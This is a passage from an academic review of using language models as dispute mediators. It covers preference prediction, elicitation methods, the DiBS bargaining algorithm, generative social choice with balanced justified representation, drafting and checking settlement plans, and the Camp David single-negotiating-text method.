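Models can also predict some people better than others. Peng and colleagues found their twins more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics, and the models in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* predicted college-educated people better than others. But in *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026), which concerns how people label texts, error rates were mostly similar across groups in three datasets. The largest gap was in one dataset where the model was wrong 38 per cent of the time for Black evaluators and 23 to 30 per cent for others. Uneven errors do more damage in a dispute than in a survey because a dispute involves only two people. If a model predicts a landlord's wishes more accurately than a tenant's, most of the mistakes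 in the plan will be about what the tenant wants.

### What disputants leave out

Survey respondents have little reason to hide their opinions, but people in a dispute tend to state their positions (what they demand) and leave out their interests (why they want it). In a dialogue from Hale and Gratch, the seller refuses a refund until the mediator asks about returning the jersey. The seller then says a full refund would be fine, and that the real problem is that the buyer complained in public without getting in touch first. A model that inferred the seller's priorities from the refusal alone would have overestimated how much the money mattered.

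People can also want the same thing for different reasons. Hale and colleagues asked participants to justify their weights in a sentence, and one who wanted to keep a bad review up explained, "He's a crook and will defraud others". A second person might want to keep the review up to get even, and a third to have something to trade, but all three could give it 14 points. A plan that replaces the review with a short factual warning might satisfy the first person but would do little for the one who wants revenge.

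Parties also hide their limits, since a seller who admits she would pay $40 is unlikely to get a deal at $20. *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (2026) presents a method that infers priorities from offers and conversation. It starts with many possible sets of priorities and raises the probability of those that fit each new offer or remark. This worked better than having a language model infer the priorities directly. But the method assumes people speak sincerely, and it does not estimate the worst deal they would accept. A mediator needs that limit to know whether a party would prefer a plan to going to court.

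### How ten points can change the plan

Suppose the model predicts the buyer's scores perfectly but gets the seller's wrong. It predicts 49 points for the refund instead of 39, and 20 for removing the buyer's review instead of 30.

| Plan (both parties apologise) | Buyer | Seller, true | Seller, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| P3: full refund, only the buyer's review withdrawn | 70 | 61 | 51 |
| P5: half refund, both reviews kept | 55.5 | 50.5 | 55.5 |
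| P8: half refund, both reviews withdrawn | 57.5 | 64.5 | 59.5 |

The egalitarian rule picks the plan for which the lower of the two parties' scores is highest. It should choose P3, whose lower score is 61, but with the predicted scores P3's lower score is 51, so P8 wins with 57.5. Although the mistake was about the seller, it leaves the buyer 12.5 points worse off, while the seller gains 3.5. Moving just four points between the two weights would have been enough to change the winner. Some rules are less sensitive, and one that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over the average verdict would still choose P3, though only by 289 to 285.

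Neither party would be likely to notice the mistake, because both prefer P8 to court and could accept it. A large error in the other direction is easier to spot. Suppose the model assumes the average weights, but this seller puts x more points on the money and x fewer on the buyer's review. P3 is then worth 61 − x to the seller, and court is worth 35.5 + x/2. If x is above 17, the seller does better in court and should reject P3. Sellers' weights on the refund varied enough that such a seller would not be unusual.

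An error of ten points is not large compared with the average error in the abortion test either, which was about 15 per cent of the range. Nobody has run such a test on settlement plans.

### Ways of asking

Dividing 100 points among the issues gives a model precise numbers, but people find it hard. *AutoMed* (Chalamish and Kraus, 2010) compared this method with ranking in 24 pairs of students negotiating a job contract. One partner in each pair divided the 100 points and put numbers on the possible outcomes, while the other only ranked the issues and outcomes. Ranking took 3 minutes 32 seconds on average, and giving numbers took 5 minutes 6 seconds. The students also found ranking easier and thought it more accurate, although the experiment did not check accuracy independently. The paper adds that numbers are especially hard to give when a dispute involves serious injury or imprisonment.

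A ranking doesn't show how much more one issue matters than another. AutoMed, an automated mediator, converts ranks into rough scores. With four issues, the most important counts 4 and the least important 1. On this scale, the buyer's score for P3 is 5, from the refund and the apology. P10, which has no refund but removes the seller's review and keeps the buyer's, gets 6. With the original points, the buyer scores 70 under P3 and only 43 under P10, so the ranking reverses the buyer's clear preference for P3.

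Choosing between two plans is easier than scoring them, and a well-chosen pair can expose a mistake in the model's predictions. In the example above, the model predicts that the seller prefers P5 to P3, by 55.5 to 51, but the real seller prefers P3, by 61 to 50.5. Asking the seller to choose between the two would reveal the error. Ranking all twelve plans this way could take about 30 questions, so it makes more sense to reserve paired choices for close decisions.

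In free text, parties can raise issues that are on nobody's list, such as the buyer's reason for posting the review. They are often vague about trade-offs, so somebody has to ask follow-up questions. Mediators often don't get the chance to do this before the first session. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (Bergen and Kraus, 2026) cites a survey of over 1,000 mediators in which 34 per cent skipped substantive talks before that session in civil cases, and 61 per cent in family cases.

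Bergen and Kraus had 38 students prepare for an imaginary dispute with roommates over chores, guests and quiet hours. Each talked privately for eight to ten minutes, 20 of them with a system built on GPT-4o and 18 with a professional mediator. One part of the system asked questions, and another estimated the student's priorities, mood and willingness to cooperate, among other things. Its estimates had a root-mean-square error of 0.61, compared with 0.95 for the mediators, and they improved as the conversation went on. This is encouraging evidence for asking follow-up questions, but the samples were small, and the study did not test whether the estimates could predict how students would choose between complete agreements.

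The interview may also have changed how much students cared about the issues, which it was meant to measure. The system affirmed what students said in 36.6 per cent of its messages, about twice as often as the human mediators. Students rated the issues 0.20 points more important on a five-point scale after talking to the system, but 0.36 points less important after talking to a human. Bergen and Kraus then told the system to challenge vague answers and agree less, which cut the affirming messages to 16.8 per cent. Priorities can also drift during the dispute, so it is worth asking the parties again before proposing a plan.

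A sensible interview would probably combine these methods, starting with free text, then moving to points or a ranking, and ending with a few choices between plans that score almost the same. Nobody has yet tested that sequence on real disputants.

### Knowing only which way to move a draft

*Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities* (Gupta, Murthy and colleagues, 2025) describes a mediator that uses no scores. The mediator starts with a draft and learns only the direction in which each party would most like to change it. If a tenant owes rent, for instance, the draft might set a monthly payment and a final date. The tenant's direction could be "much lower payments and a slightly later date". This shows which term matters more to the tenant, but not whether the tenant cares more than the landlord.

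In mathematical terms, x is the list of terms in the draft, and ℓᵢ(x) is party i's cost, which is utility with the sign reversed. The direction oracle returns

dᵢ(x) = −∇ℓᵢ(x) / ‖∇ℓᵢ(x)‖

The gradient ∇ℓᵢ(x) points in the direction where the cost rises fastest, so the minus sign gives the direction of fastest improvement. Dividing by the gradient's length removes information about how strongly the party feels. The oracle returns zero at a party's favourite draft.

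This protects the result against distorted scores. Let x be the share of the refund that the seller pays, and suppose that the seller's cost is x², the buyer's is (1 − x)², and failing to agree costs each of them 1. Two standard bargaining rules, the Nash solution and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, both give a half refund. If the seller's cost is x⁴ instead, the two rules give refunds of about 60 and 62 per cent. The seller still prefers a smaller refund in every comparison, so a mediator who knows only directions can't distinguish the two cases. Gupta and colleagues use this argument to prove that no method based on directions alone can always find either solution.

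Simply adding up the directions doesn't work either. The seller pulls towards no refund and the buyer towards a full one with equal force, so the draft stays wherever it started. The researchers' algorithm, DiBS, gives each party a stronger pull the further the draft is from that party's favourite:

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + αₖ Σ ‖xₖ − xᵢ*‖ dᵢ(xₖ)

Here xₖ is the current draft, xᵢ* is party i's favourite, αₖ is the step size, and the sum runs over the parties. Suppose the first draft has a 90 per cent refund. It is 0.9 away from the seller's favourite and 0.1 from the buyer's, so the differences add up to 0.8 towards a smaller refund. With a step size of a quarter, the refund drops to 70 per cent, then 60, then 55, and approaches 50.

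If the parties' cost functions are convex and differentiable, and the possible drafts form a convex set with the efficient ones in its interior, DiBS has at least one resting point. At any resting point, no small change gives every party a clear improvement. If the cost functions are strictly convex, no other draft could make one party better off without hurting another. The result does not depend on the order in which the parties are listed, or on any rescaling of a party's utility that preserves its order of preferences. If there is only one resting point, removing unchosen drafts doesn't change the outcome.

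Gupta and colleagues need stronger assumptions to prove that the algorithm reaches a resting point from any start. The costs must be strongly convex, which means they curve upwards by at least some minimum amount everywhere, and their slopes must not change too abruptly. The steps must also shrink at a suitable rate. The proof puts no limit on how many steps the algorithm takes to reach the resting point. Ordinary preferences about money can violate strong convexity. In the jersey example, a full refund costs the seller exactly twice as much as a half refund, so the seller's costs follow a straight line.

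The mediator can propose small changes and ask each party whether it prefers them, with "yes", "no" or "indifferent" as the answer. Existing algorithms can estimate each party's direction from these answers, so the parties don't have to describe it in words. Gupta and colleagues tested this with ten simulated investors who had to agree on a shared portfolio of 5 to 50 stocks. They allowed between 1 and 10,000 questions per investor at every step. More questions gave better results, and larger portfolios needed more questions. No real person would answer thousands of questions about a draft. A language model could answer on the party's behalf, but the mediator would then depend on the model's predictions again.

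DiBS suits disputes about quantities, such as payments, dates or hours with a child. It doesn't suit yes-or-no issues, such as whether to take down a review, because they have no halfway point. When only one quantity is in dispute, DiBS always settles midway between the values the two parties prefer, however much more the issue matters to one of them. This gives both a reason to exaggerate what they want. The update also ignores the disagreement point, so the final draft could be worse for someone than going to court. A mediator would still have to ask both parties whether they prefer the draft to a trial.

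## Writing candidate plans

DiBS needs an existing draft to improve. In generative social choice, the generative query takes what each person has said and returns a new option, which serves as the draft.

### What the query asks for

Fish and colleagues define the query as

GEN(S, r) = argmax over α ∈ U of max₍ᵣ₎ { uᵢ(α) : i ∈ S }

Here S is the group, U is the set of all possible options, and max₍ᵣ₎ is the r-th highest utility in the list.

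Suppose four heirs are dividing an estate. Plan A is worth 70, 65, 60 and 20 to them, and Plan B is worth 50, 50, 45 and 45. With r = 4, the query compares the plans' lowest scores, 20 and 45, and returns B. With r = 3, it compares the third-highest scores, 60 and 45, and returns A, so the fourth heir's score of 20 no longer affects the result. With r = 1, it compares only the highest scores, 70 and 50, and again returns A.

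A low r is useful in a survey that will publish several statements, since each can fit some people closely. A settlement that every heir must sign needs r to equal the size of the group. A mediator could still use r = 1 to check a party's profile. If the seller dislikes the draft that the model predicts the seller will like most, the model is wrong about the seller's preferences.

The query needs two changes to suit disputes. In the survey, U contains every well-formed statement on the topic, but many well-formed settlement plans are illegal or impossible, so U has to exclude them. The query also has to account for what the parties could get in court. Suppose a neutral finds that the seller did send the wrong jersey, so the buyer's truthful review has to stay up and court would give the buyer 71 points and the seller 16. Among the six plans that keep the review, P5 has the highest minimum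 score, with 55.5 for the buyer and 50.5 for the seller, but the buyer would reject it and go to court. If the query uses each party's gain over court instead, it returns P1, which gains the buyer 13 points and the seller 15.

### How GPT-4o wrote for a group

Because GPT-4o could write for a given group but was poor at choosing one, Fish and colleagues split the work into steps.

GPT-4o first condenses each participant's answers into lists of main concerns, examples and personal background, with a short overall summary. The researchers leave out the participant's ratings so that the model won't imitate the sample statements. They then draw 50 points at random from the summaries and have the model score how much each participant agrees with each one. A standard clustering algorithm then groups participants whose 50 scores are similar.

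For each group, another prompt has the model list common themes and main disagreements, decide how to handle each one, and then write a statement meant to please the least satisfied member as much as possible. The model does this for groups of different sizes, and the method selects the statement with the best predicted ratings.

A two-party dispute needs only the writing prompt, unless one side is a large group, such as forty tenants who disagree about whether they want repairs or lower rent.

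To evaluate GPT-4o's writing, the researchers drew 1,000 random groups of four participants and compared the statements it wrote for each group with those the members had written themselves.

| Comparison | GPT-4o wins | Expected if both wrote equally well |
|---|---|---|
| One statement against another member's, by one person's rating | 74.5% | 50% |
| One statement against all four members', by the lowest rating in the group | 61.1% | 20% |
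| Best of four statements against all four members', by the lowest rating | 79.0% | 50% |

The improvement in the last row is smaller than it seems, because with four attempts GPT-4o would win half the time even if it wrote no better than the participants.

A bigger problem is that the participants never saw the statements. GPT-4o wrote them and also predicted how participants would rate them. In one comparison, GPT-4o's statements won 87.2 per cent of the time, while an earlier system by Michiel Bakker and colleagues, tested with real people's ratings, won 78 per cent. Fish and colleagues caution that the two tests differed in several other ways.

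The comparison would also be too easy in a dispute, because a party's own demand would take the place of a participant's own statement. In the jersey case, the buyer's favourite plan leaves the seller with 15 points, and the seller's favourite leaves the buyer with 13. The lowest score under each of the other ten plans is higher than under either favourite. A fair test would compare the model's plans with drafts by experienced mediators.

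### Writing many drafts

Sampling requires less of the model. The model writes many drafts independently, and a voting or bargaining rule chooses among them, so the model doesn't have to recognise which drafts are good. If each draft has a one-in-twenty chance of being good, 60 drafts have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one good draft (1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95). The Habermas Machine, a system for writing group statements, also chooses among complete drafts, whereas *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* applies a fairness rule to each token as the model writes.

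Fish and colleagues found that a few extra attempts helped. In each of 50 trials, they drew 80 participants and looked for a statement that at least 20 of them would rate highly. One attempt was enough about half the time, but some attempts went badly. With four attempts, each based on a different cluster, they almost always found a statement that at least 20 people would give close to the top rating, again according to GPT-4o's predictions.

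More drafts don't help if they all resemble each other. A model could write 60 ways of splitting the refund and never mention the reviews. It is safer to vary the instructions, for example by asking for some plans with no payment and others in which the buyer returns the jersey.

Choosing the draft with the highest predicted score also favours drafts that the model has overrated. Suppose 100 drafts are all worth 50 points to the seller, and the predictions have random errors with a standard deviation of 10. The top draft will have a predicted score of about 75, compared with about 65 if there were only ten drafts. A mediator can reduce this problem by using predictions only to make a shortlist, then asking the parties to compare the shortlisted plans.

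### Revising a draft towards balance

A model can also revise its drafts using feedback on how close they are to each side's view. Bhattacharyya, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Generating Place-Based Compromises Between Two Points of View* (2026), using 2,400 pairs of opinions about public places. In each pair, one person felt safe or welcome somewhere, such as a park, and another felt unsafe or excluded in a similar place. Both suggested improvements, and Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model from 2024, had to write a compromise.

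With a single prompt, Claude often addressed only one person's concerns. In one example, the first writer likes a park's openness and sense of community and the second complains about dogs off the leash, but all four drafts are about dogs. The researchers then told Claude to list each person's suggestions and what they had in common before writing. In the most elaborate version, a separate model scored each draft's "empathic similarity" to each view, meaning how closely their emotional content matched. Claude saw both scores and revised the draft to raise them. The gap between the scores measured balance, with zero meaning that the draft was equally close to both views.

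Fifty people then each took the role of one of the two writers and rated drafts from 1 to 100. They saw five texts for each pair of views.

| Text | Share of first choices |
|---|---|
| Revised with similarity scores, first draft | 37% |
| Revised with similarity scores, second draft | 40% |
| Suggestions listed first, no scores | 18% |
| Single prompt | 5% |
| The other person's own suggestion | 0% |

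The revised drafts clearly beat the single prompt, but the study doesn't establish that balance was the reason. In the park example, the revised drafts are several sentences long and combine more measures, while the drafts written without scores are one sentence each, so the raters may have liked the extra detail. The team also tried a version in which Claude scored its own drafts, which would have been a useful comparison, but the raters didn't see it. The raters were also playing a role and gave up nothing by accepting a suggestion.

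Balance alone is a poor goal. Of the twelve jersey plans, P5 has the smallest gap between the two parties' scores, at 55.5 and 50.5, but both parties prefer P3, which scores 70 and 61. A draft unrelated to either party's view could also have a gap of zero. Asking Claude to raise both scores partly guards against this, and Bhattacharyya and colleagues want future versions to put more weight on closeness to both sides.

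The team also trained two much smaller models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, on Claude's compromises so that the models could draft their own without the scoring step. A mediator could run a model of this size on her own computer, which would keep the parties' papers private. After training, both models' wording was closer to Claude's, and Mistral's drafts were better balanced. The 50 raters judged only Claude's drafts, though, so nobody knows whether people would accept the smaller models' compromises.

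### Building agreement group by group

When a dispute has many parties, a mediator may not find a text for everyone in one step. *AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation* (Briman, Shapiro and Talmon, 2025) describes a way to build agreement gradually. Each person has an ideal text and starts as a group of one. In each round, a mediator picks two groups and proposes a text that lies between their positions. In the simplest version, members of the two groups join a new group around this text if it is closer to their ideal than the status quo is. The process stops when one group contains a majority.

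To measure closeness, a program turns each sentence into 512 numbers that represent its meaning. The mediator's target is the average of the two groups' positions, weighted by group size. If three people hold one position and one person holds another, the target is a quarter of the way from the larger group's position to the smaller group's. GPT-3.5 then writes ten sentences that combine the two positions, and the mediator proposes the one closest to the target.

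In simulations about global warming, with sentences of at most 15 words, the best prompt asked for ten sentences and took an average of 4.8 rounds to produce a majority. Two other prompts for ten sentences took 5.1 and 5.5 rounds, a prompt for one sentence took 7.5, and proposing a random sentence took 41.8. Most of the benefit therefore came from writing a sentence that combined the two positions, and choosing among ten drafts added a smaller gain.

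No people took part in these simulations. GPT-3.5 wrote the participants' ideal sentences, and a distance-based formula determined what they would accept. The results show that the mediator can reach a target quickly, but not that real people would agree to the text. Distance between sentences is also a risky guide to what a contract means, because sentences with the same words can impose opposite duties, as in "the seller refunds the buyer" and "the buyer refunds the seller."

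The step-by-step approach could still help neighbours or creditors find partial agreements. Briman and colleagues let users choose how much agreement the process must reach before it stops, up to full consensus. A settlement would need full consensus, because a majority of creditors can't normally waive the others' claims.

### What a plan needs

The buyer and the seller might both strongly agree that customers should receive what they ordered. That would score well as an opinion statement, but it wouldn't settle their dispute. Bhattacharyya and colleagues similarly distinguish consensus, a statement people already agree on, from compromise, which requires concessions.

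A plan also has to work as an agreement. *When Large Language Models Meet Law* (2025), a survey of legal uses of language models, stresses that settlement agreements must be clear, legally sound and faithful to the terms the parties reached. For a compromise plan, this means meeting five requirements.

| Requirement | A draft that fails | A better draft |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible | The seller sends the right jersey by Friday, although it is out of stock | The seller refunds the price |
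| Lawful | The seller pays the buyer to remove a truthful review | The review stays up and the seller posts a reply |
| Complete | Full refund, buyer's review withdrawn, two apologies | The same, plus who keeps the jersey and who pays any postage |
| Checkable | The seller refunds the buyer promptly | The seller refunds the full price to the buyer's card by 1 March |
| Explicit about breach | Nothing about late payment | If the refund is late, the buyer may sue for the full price |

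By this standard, P3 is only an outline. It doesn't settle who keeps the jersey, or whether the buyer must take the review down before the money arrives. If the buyer takes it down first and the seller then refuses to pay, the buyer has lost some bargaining power.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research*, provide some evidence on the first three requirements. They simulated mediation in 330 real disputes from a database run by China's Supreme People's Court. For 20 of these disputes, legal experts also wrote out how the mediation might have gone, and experts compared these accounts with the simulations.

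The experts saw no difference in feasibility in 18 of the 20 cases, in legality in 19, and in coverage of the parties' claims in 17. They preferred the human version in most of the remaining comparisons. These results are encouraging, but two versions that tied on legality could still have the same legal flaw.

Another test in the same study gave worse results. Experts had listed the legal provisions relevant to each dispute, and the test measured what share of them language models could identify. Seven models found between 3 and 30 per cent without a search tool, and between 17 and 36 per cent with a tool that retrieved ten provisions. A plan can be lawful without citing every relevant provision, but a model that misses most of them can't reliably check whether its own plan breaks the law.

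### One text and two critics at Camp David

Human mediators have long used the single negotiating text method to write complete agreements for parties who can barely talk to each other. The mediator writes one draft and asks each side what is wrong with it. Neither side edits the draft or commits to it. The mediator revises it and asks again until she can't improve it, and only then asks both sides for a yes or no. Each side can criticize a clause without conceding the others, and neither has to defend a proposal of its own. In *A History of Roger Fisher's Single Negotiating Text*, Simmons credits the method to Fisher, co-author of the negotiation guide *Getting to Yes*, and describes its use in the 1978 Camp David talks between Egypt and Israel.

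President Jimmy Carter hosted the talks at his country retreat in Maryland. The Egyptian president, Anwar Sadat, opened with a demanding proposal, and he and the Israeli prime minister, Menachem Begin, were soon arguing heatedly. According to DocsTeach's *Jimmy Carter's Handwritten Notes About a "Framework for a Settlement*", the two leaders soon stopped speaking to each other, and Carter carried proposals between them. His team also wrote its own text. *Draft Text Prepared by the Assistant Secretary of State*, an early version by the American diplomat Saunders, already has the form of a finished agreement. It states that the leaders "have agreed on the following framework" and leaves a blank for the date the talks would end.

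The Office of the Historian's *Draft Summary of Meetings*, a US government record of the talks, gives the sequence of revisions. On 10 September, the Americans gave their draft to the Israelis, who discussed objections and changes until three in the morning. The next day, Carter went through a revised version with Sadat. The Egyptians complained that it retreated from earlier American positions and didn't clearly mention withdrawal from the Sinai Peninsula. They submitted written comments on 12 September. On 13 September, Carter spent nearly eleven hours redrafting with one adviser from each side. By the time the leaders signed on 17 September, the single text had become two, one for the Sinai and one for the wider region.

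In the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*, the Egyptians also ask whether the American paper is a compromise between the two positions or a statement of American views. Parties who receive a plan from a language model could reasonably ask the same question.

The two parts of the agreement turned out very differently. Quandt (2016), a member of the American team, concluded that the accords succeeded only in resolving the dispute between Egypt and Israel. The detailed formula for Palestinian self-government in the West Bank and Gaza was never put into effect. The signed Sinai text, reproduced by Indiana University Press, required Israeli forces to withdraw east of a line between two named places within three to nine months of a peace treaty. Anyone could check whether this had happened, although the text left the exact line for later agreement. Besides their more precise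 wording, the Sinai terms had the signatures of both Egypt and Israel, while the Palestinians had not agreed to the formula for governing them.

Camp David is also weak evidence that redrafting is enough by itself. On 15 September, Carter had to persuade the Egyptian delegation not to leave, and the Americans told Israel that they were ready to provide military equipment, neither of which a language model has the influence to do. According to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, no official notes survive for many of Carter's meetings, so it is hard to tell how much the drafting method contributed.

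The method suggests that adding each side's objections to earlier drafts would be a useful change to the generative query. In Fish and colleagues' process, the model writes from what people said at the start, whereas Carter learned more about each side from its objections to every draft. A language model could revise a plan within seconds of receiving an objection, but it might also change clauses that nobody had criticised. A mediator should therefore use ordinary software to mark every difference between versions.

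### How drafts fail

Vague wording is hard to catch because both sides like it. If a plan requires the seller to "make appropriate amends", the buyer may imagine a full refund and the seller an apology. Both could accept the plan, then resume the dispute a week later. Early in their work, Fish and colleagues found that GPT-4o sometimes just described abortion as a controversial topic, so they added a filter to remove statements that took no position.

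Such a filter would miss "appropriate amends", because the phrase does take a position. A better check is to ask each party privately how the plan would apply to a specific case, such as a refund that arrives after 20 days. If their answers differ, the clause needs rewriting.

Parties can be reluctant to accept a plan even when its terms are clear, and still say yes. In simulations by Chen and colleagues, disputants told to put the other side's interests first accepted 97 per cent of the settlements. The average consensus score was 75.5 out of 100, but satisfaction was only 53. Counting acceptances alone would have hidden this difference, so a mediator should also ask each party what they still dislike about the plan.

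The mediator has to check for invented facts differently. A draft might refer to a 30-day return policy that the seller never had, or cite a law that doesn't exist. The mediator can require a source for every factual claim, such as a receipt, a message or a statement by one of the parties, and then read the source to confirm the claim. Legal citations should be looked up in an official database. In Chen's study, the models missed most of the relevant provisions even with search tools, so a lawyer should also look for laws that the draft leaves out.

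Other drafts contain terms that bind nobody. "Both reviews will be removed" leaves out who has to remove them. "The website will delete both reviews" names the website, which isn't a party to the agreement and can ignore it. The mediator can go through the plan one sentence at a time and write down who must act, what they must do, by when, and what happens if they don't. Any blank is a gap in the plan. If someone who must act isn't going to sign, they must agree separately or the term must be removed.

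A language model could do a first pass of all these checks, preferably a different model from the one that wrote the plan. Bhattacharyya and colleagues found that when Claude scored its own compromises, the scores went up but the drafts hardly improved.

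## Sets of plans that represent every sizeable group

Nine residents complain about noise from a bar on their street. Six want it to close earlier. The other three often come home late and would rather have the building soundproofed. A mediator wants to give the bar's owner three plans that together reflect what the residents want, and has to decide how many should be about closing times.

A slate is a small set of options that together represent a population. Tenants who share a landlord, or the members of a class action, could need a slate for the same reason the nine residents do. Fish and colleagues designed their process to produce slates of opinion statements, but nobody has yet tried it on settlement plans.

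### Which groups deserve a plan

Suppose first that residents approve or disapprove of each plan. The six approve every plan with earlier closing, the three approve every plan with soundproofing, and no plan is approved by both groups. Approval voting picks the plans with the most approvals, so all three chosen plans would involve earlier closing. Aziz, Brill and colleagues (2014) describe the general problem in *Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting*. If 51 per cent of voters approve one set of candidates and everyone else approves a different set, the minority may get no representatives.

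Under their solution, if n people get k options, every group of n/k people who agree on something deserves one of those options. A slate of k options provides justified representation if, in every group of at least n/k people who all approve some option, at least one person approves something on the slate. On this street n/k is 3, so the residents who want soundproofing can claim a plan, but two residents who wanted a doorman could not.

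This condition still allows a lopsided slate. One closing plan and two soundproofing plans would satisfy it, because every resident approves something, but two-thirds of the residents would get only one-third of the slate. Fish and colleagues therefore add a requirement they call balanced justified representation (BJR). Each person must be matched to one option, with roughly equal numbers at each. Only three of the six residents who want earlier closing can be matched to the single closing plan. The other three must be matched to soundproofing plans, although they would all approve a second closing plan and are numerous enough to deserve one. Only a slate with two closing plans and one soundproofing plan satisfies BJR.

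The formal definition uses scores instead of approvals. A slate W satisfies BJR if some matching ω assigns n/k people (rounded up or down) to each option, and no group S, possible option α and threshold θ meet all three of these conditions:

- |S| ≥ n/k
- uᵢ(α) ≥ θ for everyone in S
- uᵢ(ω(i)) < θ for everyone in S

It might seem simpler to drop the threshold and let a group object whenever all its members prefer α to what they have. Fish and colleagues show that in some cases no slate would then pass. Their example works for six tenants in two buildings who will receive three plans. The tenants in one building score its possible plans as follows:

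| Tenant | Plan X | Plan Y | Plan Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The other building has three plans of its own with the same pattern of scores, and each tenant cares only about their own building. The slate has only three places, so one building gets at most one plan. If that plan is X, tenants 2 and 3 both prefer Y, and two people are enough to object. Choosing Y or Z instead just changes which two object. Under BJR, tenants 2 and 3 have no valid complaint about X. They would need a threshold higher than what either gets now but no higher than what Y would give each of them. No such threshold exists, because tenant 2 already gets 1 from X and tenant 3 would get only 1 from Y.

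A weakness of BJR is that a minority can lose its claim to representation because one member would be equally happy with another plan. Suppose one of the three soundproofing residents would be equally happy with earlier closing. A slate of three closing plans then satisfies BJR, because the two residents who dislike it are too few to object.

### Building the slate one plan at a time

To see how the process works, suppose that the six residents who want earlier closing are three with early shifts and three with young children, and that the scores are:

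| Plan | Early shifts (3 people) | Young children (3) | Home late (3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close at 10 on weeknights | 90 | 40 | 20 |
| Close at 11 every night | 80 | 70 | 20 |
| Soundproof the building | 30 | 30 | 85 |
| Close half an hour earlier and soundproof the windows | 55 | 55 | 60 |

In each round, the generative query looks for the plan that best serves some group of n/k remaining people. Here n/k is three, so the query compares the plans' third-highest scores. The process adds the winning plan to the slate, uses discriminative queries to find the three people who like it most, and removes them.

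1. With all nine residents present, the third-highest scores are 90, 80, 85 and 60. The weeknight plan wins, and the three residents with early shifts leave.
2. Among the remaining six, the third-highest scores are 40, 70, 85 and 60. Soundproofing wins, and the three who come home late leave.
3. The parents are left, and closing at 11 every night is their best plan, at 70.

Ten residents would leave in groups of four, three and three.

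To prove that the result satisfies BJR, take any group of at least n/k people who all give some option α a score of θ or more, and look at the first round in which the process removes one of them. The whole group was still present when that round began, so at least n/k of the remaining people scored α at θ or higher. The query returns the option with the highest score level that at least n/k of the remaining people all reach. Everyone removed with that option therefore scores it at θ or higher, including at least one member of the group, so the group fails the third condition for an objection.

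### When the model can read only a few profiles

In the first round, the query must include every resident's views. This is easy for nine people, but the prompt grows with the number of people, and language models can struggle to use all of a very long prompt. Fish and colleagues therefore ask what a process can guarantee if each query covers only a few people.

A process that chooses three plans for nine residents cannot guarantee representation if it asks the model about only two residents at a time. Suppose all nine would approve one plan, and each pair also has a plan that only those two would approve. When asked about any pair, the model can correctly return that pair's own plan and never the popular one. Three such plans satisfy at most six residents, leaving at least three who approve nothing on the slate, although they would all approve the popular plan. For n residents and k plans,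 the same argument applies to any process whose queries each cover at most (n/k)(1 − 1/k) people, however many queries it makes.

Queries limited to three profiles can work in principle, because the process can try all 84 possible trios and keep the best answer. This soon becomes impractical for larger groups, since 100 people contain more than 500 quintillion groups of 20. Fish and colleagues prove that even if each query could cover an eighth of the population, no process can guarantee BJR in every case with fewer than (2/k)e^(n/12k) generative queries. For a slate of four, the minimum is four queries for 96 people but about 560 million for 1,000.

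These worst cases require a great many plans, each appealing to one arbitrary small group and nobody else. Real preferences are more orderly. Suppose three residents want the bar to close at 10, 11 and midnight, and each resident's satisfaction falls by the same amount for every minute the closing time differs from their ideal. Any closing time that satisfies the first and third residents also satisfies the second.

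The VC dimension, a standard measure from learning theory, makes this idea precise. It is the size of the largest set of people for which every subset has an option that reaches some threshold for everyone in that subset and no one else in the set. For closing times it is 2, since any three residents have the problem just described. If people and options are points in three-dimensional space and people prefer closer options, it is 4.

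When the VC dimension d is finite, the process can work from random samples. In each round it draws some people, drops those whom it has already removed, and runs the generative query on the rest. Discriminative queries, which read one profile at a time, then find the plan's supporters in the whole remaining population. Fish and colleagues prove that this gives BJR with probability at least 1 − δ if the sample size is of the order

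k⁴(d + log(k/δ))

The required sample size does not depend on the population size n, so the same sample would do for ten thousand tenants or ten million. It grows quickly with the number of plans in the slate, and going from three plans to six multiplies it by at least 16. For an apartment block, it would be simpler to have the model read input from every tenant.

Kraiczy, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation*, also use sampling, but to help chat assistants give representative answers on contentious questions. They consider the generative query too slow for this because it takes many calls to a model. Their method keeps a pool of simulated people, based on a random sample of the population, and asks only a few of them about each question. Under certain assumptions about preferences, the pool needs to grow only with the logarithm of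 the population. One of their two tests used personal questions from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", where people describe conflicts and ask whether they were in the wrong. The method represented the pool better than random choice or ordinary clustering, but the test did not measure whether real people felt represented.

### The abortion-policy pilot

Fish and colleagues tested their whole process on the abortion survey in August 2024. The 100 participants matched the US population in gender and 2020 vote. The process produced five statements from their answers. Three favour broadly legal abortion, one favours making it illegal in most cases, and one expresses discomfort with abortion but supports allowing it in cases such as rape or danger to the mother's life.

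A new sample of 100 people then rated how well each statement captured their view, from "very poorly" (0) to "exceptionally" (6). The researchers matched 20 people to each statement so as to maximize the average rating. For comparison, they gave GPT-4o all the original answers in a single prompt and asked it for five statements.

| Result among the fresh 100 people | Greedy process | Single prompt |
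|---|---|---|
| Matched statement fits "exceptionally" | 54 | 50 |
| Matched statement fits "excellently" | 30 | 28 |
| Matched statement fits less than "well" | 1 | 3 |
| Average rating | 5.31 | 5.15 |
| Largest group with a common objection (20 would violate BJR) | 5 | 9 |

It is impressive that 84 people felt "excellently" or "exceptionally" represented, since none of them had supplied the answers behind the statements. Participants' average rating across all ten statements was only 2.74, so generous rating doesn't explain the result. But the single prompt reached 78 without any voting theory, so the process accounts for only a small part of the success. The researchers also chose the matching after seeing the ratings, which made both slates look better.

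The last row of the table is the closest the pilot came to testing BJR. For each slate, the researchers looked for a group of people whom a statement from the other slate would have served better, by a common threshold. Neither slate came near a violation, but this check covered only five of all the alternative statements someone could write.

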